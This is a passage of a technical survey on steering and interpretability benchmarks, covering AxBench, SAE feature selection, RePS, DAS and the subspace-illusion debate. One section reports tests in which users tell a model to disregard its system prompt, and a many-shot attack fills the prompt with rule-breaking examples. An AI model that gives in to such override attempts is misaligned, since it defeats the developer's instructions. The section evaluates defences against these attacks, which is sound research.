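RAVEL's Iso score is a much stricter test than the instruction mark, because it checks whether the model still gives the right answer about particular other attributes. The instruction mark covers only the topic, since the judge's prompt tells it to ignore coherence and informativeness and doesn't ask whether the text is true. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an ornithology feature and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model wrote that he started life as a plain, mousey-looking bird and grew up in Argentina. The judge still gave it 1 out of 2 for the instruction. A test like Iso would ask where Disney was born while the feature was active and count a wrong answer as a failure.

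A high AxBench score therefore doesn't show that a method has isolated a concept. A vector for "France" could also make the model write about wine and change its answers about other countries, with little effect on the score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader set of measures for steering methods and applies it to AxBench's concepts.

### Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output

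Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong SAE features. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes next, and few do both strongly.

To tell them apart, they project a feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

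P = (1 − rank/vocabulary size) · probability of the token

The output score is the increase in P over a run without amplification. It takes only one forward pass per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

In general, features in early layers had high input scores and those in late layers had high output scores. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" but an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". When this feature was amplified by the right amount, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

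Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features whose output score reached a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

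They report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered features with AxBench's original scores. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than AxBench's, a gap they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with those unfiltered features, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average, because each AxBench concept belongs to one feature and is dropped with it. In a separate sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent, and the best AxBench scores came from a threshold of 0.1. ReFT-r1's scores still cover all 500 concepts at each layer, including the dropped ones. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on only the remaining concepts, or find a better SAE feature for each concept instead of dropping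 it.

Even so, the results support using the output score when steering with an SAE that offers many features to choose from. The score takes little compute and helps avoid features that won't work.

### Do SAEs match LoRA?

Jørgensen and Hansen claim that SAEs steer almost as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline if the features have better labels. Their concepts are tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They use each SAE feature to predict whether a post has a tag, and predict that it does if the feature is active on more than a threshold fraction of the post's tokens. They match features to tags by the accuracy of these predictions, drop rare tags and features with low output scores, and keep the best 50 pairs from each forum.

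On several forums, the average steering score was about the same as LoRA's in AxBench, but the two tests differ in ways that affect the comparison.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Machine-written descriptions of SAE features | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Feature–label pairs | A sample of 500 per location | Best 50 per forum |
| Steering strength | Chosen for each concept on 5 instructions | Chosen for each pair on 15 of 20 instructions |
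| SAE intervention | Adding the decoder direction | Clamping the feature |
| Layers of Gemma-2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| LoRA | Trained and tested on the same concepts | Score taken from AxBench |

In the last and most important row, Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs on one set of concepts with LoRA on another, because they didn't train a LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags are probably easier, since baseball is easier to bring into a text than "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Prompting also scored clearly higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and it stayed ahead of the SAEs. A LoRA trained on the tags might well have scored higher too.

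Selecting the best 50 pairs adds to the problem. AxBench measures how well a method steers towards concepts from a list fixed in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen measure how well SAEs steer towards the concepts that the SAEs' own features match best. This is reasonable for someone exploring a model, but it doesn't test whether an SAE can steer towards a concept that the user needs.

Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement over AxBench came mainly from their choice of features and labels, not from how they set the steering strengths. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, and they present choosing a separate strength for each as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues say that they also chose the strength separately for every concept. And when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's.

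Their best evidence about the labels is that, on the concept score alone, the tags closed most of the gap between steering and prompting. If the tags were simply easier, we would expect both methods to improve about equally. The Neuronpedia descriptions were apparently often wrong about what their features do, so AxBench partly tested the descriptions. Wu and colleagues accept this and attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the limits of automatic labelling.

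Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features that track a tag well often also produce text about it. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing features by AUROC didn't help. The cleaner concepts may explain the difference, and so may the much larger pool from which Jørgensen and Hansen selected their pairs.

The judge adds some noise to all these scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards "cavalry" and asked for a clearer version of "The chicken is ready to eat", the model added a hungry horse, but the judge scored the answer 0 for the concept. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher marks than GPT-4o mini on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Jørgensen and Hansen report that they couldn't steer Llama-3.1 8B well with its public SAEs, so their result may not extend beyond Gemma.

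### Training a steering vector on preferences

AxBench's low scores for supervised directions were not final either. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), which trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The loss rewards the vector for making the right answer more probable in two situations:

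Δ⁺ = β⁺ · log P(answer with concept) − log P(answer without), when the vector is added

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · log P(answer without) − log P(answer with concept), when the direction is removed

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Each log-probability is an average per token, and σ is the sigmoid function. The weights β⁺ and β⁻ are at least 1 and grow when the unsteered model finds the preferred answer less likely than the other one. This matters because a model almost never mentions, say, the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question. To remove the direction, the method subtracts the positive part of the hidden vector's component along w:

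h_new = h − ReLU(h·w)·w/‖w‖²

During training, the strength of the added vector also varies at random, so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

The table compares RePS with the ordinary language-modelling loss, which only makes the answer with the concept more probable. The last column is the mean of the other four.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
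|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Steering vector, ordinary loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.650 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.720 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.770 |

A single vector trained with RePS beats prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, and LoReFT trained with RePS beats it at both layers. In the 9B model, prompting is still clearly ahead.

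In AxBench, a steering vector trained with the ordinary loss, which makes the positive responses more probable, averaged 0.026. With random strengths during training and a search over 72 settings, the same kind of vector averaged 0.650, which is higher than ReFT-r1's score. More than half of the improvement from ReFT-r1 to RePS therefore doesn't require a new objective, so small differences in AxBench's original table may reflect tuning as much as the methods themselves.

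RePS helped less in larger models. On Gemma-3 12B, it raised the vector's score from 1.219 to 1.230, while prompting scored 1.486. On the 27B model, it raised the vector's score from 1.228 to 1.269, while prompting scored 1.547. These tests used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those for Gemma-2. The more flexible methods did worse than the single vector, and LoReFT with RePS scored 0.436 on the 27B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search for good settings might help.

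### Steering that imitates a prompt

Since then, at least two methods have scored slightly higher than prompting in Gemma-2 9B. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions on the activations to mimic the effect of a steering prompt. It reports the best AxBench results up to then at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, ahead of prompting and several versions of LoRA. In the 9B model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.091 for HyperSteer (2025) and 1.075 for prompting. In separate instruction-following tests, combining prompting with activation steering worked better than prompting alone, although the text became less coherent in some models.

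The prompting baseline seems reliable. A new implementation in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) scored 1.079 on Gemma-2 9B, almost the same as in AxBench.

An intervention that imitates a prompt could steer text very well without locating the concept. A prompt can change the model's activations in many ways at once, including ways that affect the plan and tone of the answer, and the intervention could reproduce all of these changes without separating the concept from the rest.

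### When a user tries to cancel the instruction

Users can tell a model to ignore its prompt, a weakness of prompting that AxBench's main test doesn't cover. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 simple rules, such as one about including a telephone number. They tried to suppress the behaviour while the user asked the model to disregard its system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives it in advance. They compared a system prompt with a RePS vector applied in the negative direction, and replaced the concept mark with 2 minus that mark so that higher scores meant better suppression.

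| Model | RePS vector | System prompt before the user's message | System prompt after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.870 | 0.427 | 0.171 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.734 | 0.275 | 0.135 |

The vector won by a wide margin because the user's text couldn't disable it. Without an attack, prompting still suppressed AxBench's ordinary concepts better, scoring 1.297 against the vector's 1.035 on the 12B model. In another attack, which filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rules, the vector beat a system prompt placed before the user's message and did about as well as one placed after it.

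## Does a high score show that the model itself uses the feature?

DAS looks for directions that change the model's answer when an experimenter swaps them. Its loss can be just as low if the model never uses those directions on ordinary inputs. For example, a later layer might respond to a direction that stays constant on all real inputs, and a trained swap can make that direction vary. The model then gives the expected answer through a path it doesn't normally take. This hardly matters for steering, where only the output text matters, but researchers use RAVEL and MIB scores as evidence about where a model keeps a concept.

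### How a swap can open a new path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a single direction can do this. It combines two components at right angles to each other:

- The disconnected component varies with the concept, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
- The dormant component can change the output, but it has the same value on the base and source inputs.

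Swapping either component alone has no effect, but swapping the combined direction changes the output because the difference along the disconnected component also moves the vector along the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues give an example with one input number x, three hidden neurons and one output number:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. Neuron 3 carries x to the output. Neuron 1 also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

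Suppose that x is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input, and that the experimenter swaps the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The component along v is 0.71 on the base and 3.54 on the source, a difference of 2.83.
2. Adding 2.83 times v to the base vector adds (2, 2, 0).
3. The new vector is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if v carried x.

| Part swapped | Vector after the swap | Output |
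|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neuron 3 still has its base value of 1 after the last swap. The extra 4 comes from neuron 2, which the swap sets to 2, a value it never takes on any input. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 separately has no effect, so the result depends on v combining them.

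Training can favour such a mixture. If a direction makes an angle α with the disconnected component, the swap moves the vector along the dormant component by cos α · sin α times the difference between the inputs. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction contains equal amounts of both components.

### The subspace illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in the MLP layers of real models. The MLP they examined in GPT-2 small has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later.

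Makelov and colleagues used sentences like those in MIB's indirect object task, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The source sentence had the same names in the opposite order. If a feature holds the position of the names, swapping it should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. They trained DAS to find one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after it.

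The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured by the logit difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred "John" on average. The figure in brackets is the share of swaps after which the model answered "John".

| Part swapped | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 124% (54.8%) |
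| DAS direction | 47% (4.2%) | 141% (74.8%) |
| Its effective part only | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% (0.0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

In the MLP, swapping activations along the DAS direction removed almost half of the model's preference, although swapping all the activations slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. Every part of the residual stream affects at least one later component, so there they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect three important attention heads. This made little difference.

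Testing on sentences with names, objects, places and a template that DAS hadn't seen in training did not expose the problem. Using a larger feature didn't avoid it either. With 100 directions in the MLP, the reduction was 62 per cent, but separating the effective and disconnected parts before swapping lowered it to 17 per cent.

Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights. They added only the change that the swap caused in this MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the preference more than the original one did. They therefore expect to find such directions in any MLP layer between two components that pass a concept through the residual stream, whether or not the layer contributes to the task.

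They consider the residual stream safer because all information at a token has to pass through it, whereas an MLP direction can duplicate a signal that bypasses the MLP. They also checked which components wrote to the DAS direction in the residual stream. Only the four heads that earlier work had linked to the position signal wrote different values for the two name orders. RAVEL and most MIB tasks use the residual stream, so the MLP result is weaker evidence against their scores than against DAS in general.

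### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that good directions can also fail the test for it.

Wu and colleagues' main example is neuron 3 in the network above, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the neuron that really carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and an effective part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the effective part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for v gives 2.6, so the test would count more strongly against neuron 3 than against the misleading direction v.

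That result depends on the length of the effective part. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so neuron 3 passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse. The test still doesn't work here, because v now passes too. The network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the effective part of both neuron 3 and v lies along it. The example is too simple to settle whether the test works in GPT-2, where the effective part of the MLP's activations has up to 768 dimensions.

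A more general objection is that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction fitted to real activations will usually include some disconnected part, even when it describes the model well. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of axes, since after a suitable rotation v plays the role that neuron 3 had. They answer that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs.

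Wu and colleagues also say that the MLP direction never worked convincingly. It changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, while GPT-2 solves the task in 91.6 per cent of cases. They repeated the experiment and got similar results, with accuracy of about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can also mean little if the model had almost no preference to begin with. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the position signal, and that three components with effects this large would together reliably change the answer.

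The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements but not on their interpretation. MIB's word-based tasks score whether the answer changes, so a direction like this one would get a low score. Makelov and colleagues did find MLP directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that often changed the model's answer about a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. But they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues criticise as overfitting. Neither group reports a clear case of a dormant path with a high score on new examples, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

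They also disagree about what would count as the true explanation. The MLP might contain two signals about the position that normally cancel each other out, and the swap might separate them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found the effect with random weights too, but they admit that a ground truth is hard to define.

### CausalGym's arbitrary labels

If DAS can create paths, it should also be able to make a model link a concept to unrelated words. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested this in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 English grammar tasks. They adapted 28 from SyntaxGym, an existing test suite, and added one on gender agreement.

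Each task uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical property. For example, the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators", and a lower one after "The authors near the senators". Some other tasks test when a sentence can contain the word "any".

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a single direction in the residual stream:

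- DAS, a linear probe and difference-in-means, which all use labels.
- Linear discriminant analysis, which also uses labels and adjusts the difference-in-means for how the activations vary within each class.
- The first principal component and the difference between two clusters, which don't use labels.
- A random direction, as a baseline.

They trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 others, using nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If the base calls for "is" and the source for "are", the effect of a swap is

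effect = log[ (P(is)/P(are) before the swap) · (P(are)/P(is) after the swap) ]

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing. For each layer, the benchmark takes the largest average effect at any position in the sentence, then averages these values over layers.

The control replaced the two correct words with unrelated ones. In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". The link between these words and the grammatical property is arbitrary, so a large effect in the control must come mostly from training the direction. Selectivity is the effect on the correct words minus the effect on the unrelated ones.

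| Pythia model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | Difference-in-means, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference-in-means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

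DAS had the largest effect in all nine models, usually more than twice that of the probe. After accounting for the control, DAS led only in the three smallest models, and its lead in the 70-million-parameter model was just 0.01. The probe was more selective in the other six, and difference-in-means was also more selective than DAS in the three largest.

Subtracting the control score slightly favours the probe. The probe's selectivity is higher than its effect, which can happen only if some of its swaps pushed the arbitrary words in the wrong direction. But even the probe's effect alone is higher than the selectivity of DAS in five of the six larger models.

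The control with arbitrary words works much like the subspace illusion. DAS can combine a component that distinguishes singular from plural with one that favours "dog" over "give", even though the two normally have no connection. A large effect in the control shows that DAS can create a connection the model lacks, but not that it did so for "is" and "are", where the model already has one. Selectivity may therefore penalise DAS too much.

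The measure of effect also rises with the model's confidence in the new word, which favors DAS. The probe's effect of 3.66 multiplies the odds of that word by about 39, which is often enough to change the answer. DAS's effect of 10.74 multiplies them by about 46,000, but much of the difference may only make the model more certain of an answer that the probe's direction had already changed. DAS's lead on RAVEL and MIB doesn't have this problem, because those scores mostly count changed answers. But neither score subtracts what the method could achieve with arbitrary answers. An equivalent control for RAVEL would replace the six continents with six unrelated words.

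DAS and the probe largely agreed on which positions in the sentence mattered at each layer, so claims about which token holds the information are safer than claims based on the size of the DAS effect. In one task, information about a negated subject moved from the subject to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and the main verb, in that order.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

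DAS can only rotate the hidden vector. A non-linear featurizer can also bend and stretch the space, which makes the problem much worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

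Suppose, in MIB's addition example, that a model correctly answers 17+25 without ever computing a carry. A sufficiently flexible featurizer could assign each prompt's hidden vector two new coordinates, one for the carry and one that identifies the prompt. Swapping in the carry from 30+47 gives the combination "carry 0, prompt 17+25", which no real prompt produces. The featurizer's inverse can map this unused combination to any hidden vector, including one that makes the model answer 32. The swap then succeeds because the featurizer contains the hypothesised algorithm.

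This requires that different prompts have different hidden vectors, and that each possible answer has at least one hidden vector that leads to it. Sutter and colleagues also assume that there are at most countably many inputs and that the network's layers can follow the order of steps in the algorithm.

The proof shows only that a suitable featurizer exists, so they also trained reversible neural networks as featurizers and tested them on separate examples. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the accuracy of rotations dropped sharply in the third layer of a small network, but non-linear featurizers were close to perfect in every layer. The most complex featurizers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even when the small network had random weights.

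They then tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object sentences. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer featurizer, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

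The theorem does not cover the results for untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. In the task with pairs of objects, no trained featurizer could match the network to an algorithm that starts by copying the first object, and accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think that their featurizer was too small.

One answer to the argument is to allow only rotations, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the theorem. But it assumes that models encode concepts along directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts aren't encoded this way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy also assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activations. If either assumption is false for a model, a rotation may miss a variable that the model uses. Rotations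 can also succeed for the wrong reason, as CausalGym showed with arbitrary labels, so allowing only rotations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Another answer is to require the featurizer to work on new data. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee this, because the featurizer in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. This is a good reason to test on entities and templates not used in training, but their experiments show that separate test examples alone are not enough. Research on probes faced the same choice between accuracy and simplicity. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise, and others reported accuracy with complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

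So a higher score on MIB's leaderboard isn't necessarily progress if it comes from a more flexible featurizer. The non-linear variants of DAS in the 2025 shared task were much simpler than an eight-layer reversible network, and one of them still failed to find the carry in addition. They may well have found better features on RAVEL. But if a future entry scored 100 on the carry with a large non-linear featurizer, that would not show that Llama-3.1 computes a carry. Such entries should also include their score on an untrained copy of the model, and a leaderboard could rank them separately from rotations.

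The argument applies less to SAEs. Their encoders are also non-linear, but their training doesn't depend on the hypothesised algorithm, so only the mask that selects features can adapt to it.

### Swaps that leave the normal range

An interchange intervention sets a feature to a value it takes on a real input, but that value may never naturally occur together with the rest of the vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory and in experiments that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution.

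*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises their distinction between harmless and pernicious shifts. A shift is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour by a mechanism the model never uses. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction causes a pernicious shift, if their interpretation is right.

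Distance from the normal range can't distinguish a misleading swap from a genuine one. In the network with three neurons, every natural vector has the form (x, 0, x). Swapping v is misleading, yet it gives the vector closest to normal, (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from the nearest natural vector. Swapping neuron 1 gives (5, 0, 1), which is 2.83 away but doesn't affect the output. Swapping neuron 3, which actually carries the feature, also gives a vector 2.83 away, because neurons 1 and 3 are always equal on real inputs.

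*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Grant and colleagues left open how to classify harmful shifts in a principled way. This is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues adapt a training loss that keeps the activations after an intervention closer to their natural distribution. They report that this makes harmful shifts less likely and keeps the results interpretable. The loss may be harder to apply to RAVEL, where a perfect country feature would have to produce combinations that no real city has, such as Japan as the country and Europe as the continent. It could therefore work against the Iso objective. The conflict should be smaller for attributes that vary more independently, such as a laureate's field and gender.

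### Checks on a high score

Each of the following checks addresses a different way in which a method could score well without finding a feature that the model uses.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New entities and prompts | The method memorised its training examples | A dormant path that works on new examples too |
| Arbitrary labels | The method can link the concept to any output equally well | A path that training can build only for the real answers |
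| Untrained model | The featurizer can produce the score without anything the model has learned | A dormant path that exists only in the trained model |
| Small feature | The swap copies most of the vector | A misleading direction, which needs only one dimension |
| Mask with the same supervision | Training on swaps explains the whole score | Whether the extra gain comes from the model's own directions or from a new path |

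RAVEL's splits already cover new entities and new prompt templates, but in separate tests. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that running the same test on an untrained model is a particularly useful check for non-linear methods. However, RAVEL and MIB keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, and an untrained model would answer almost none of them. One solution is to reuse the prompts that the trained model answered correctly.

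MDAS passes the size check on RAVEL, but a small feature isn't enough to show that the model itself uses it. In CausalGym, DAS could still produce arbitrary words using one-dimensional directions.

The mask over neurons is a useful comparison because it trains on the same swaps as DAS but is less able to build paths. In the three-neuron network, a mask can change the output only by swapping neuron 3, which actually carries the feature. Neuron 2 is 0 on every real input, and a neuron swapped in full takes its value from a real input, so the mask can't move neuron 2 away from 0. The mask isn't completely safe, though, because a single neuron may have both a disconnected and an effective part. When DAS beats the mask, running the arbitrary-label control on both would help explain why. If DAS's lead is as large on arbitrary labels as on real ones, it probably comes from the rotation's flexibility.

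Even a method that passes all five checks could have found a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the effect survived without the disconnected part of the direction, and traced which components write to the direction and which read from it. This requires a good account of how the model does the task, which researchers had for the sentences about Mary and John but rarely have for the facts in RAVEL.
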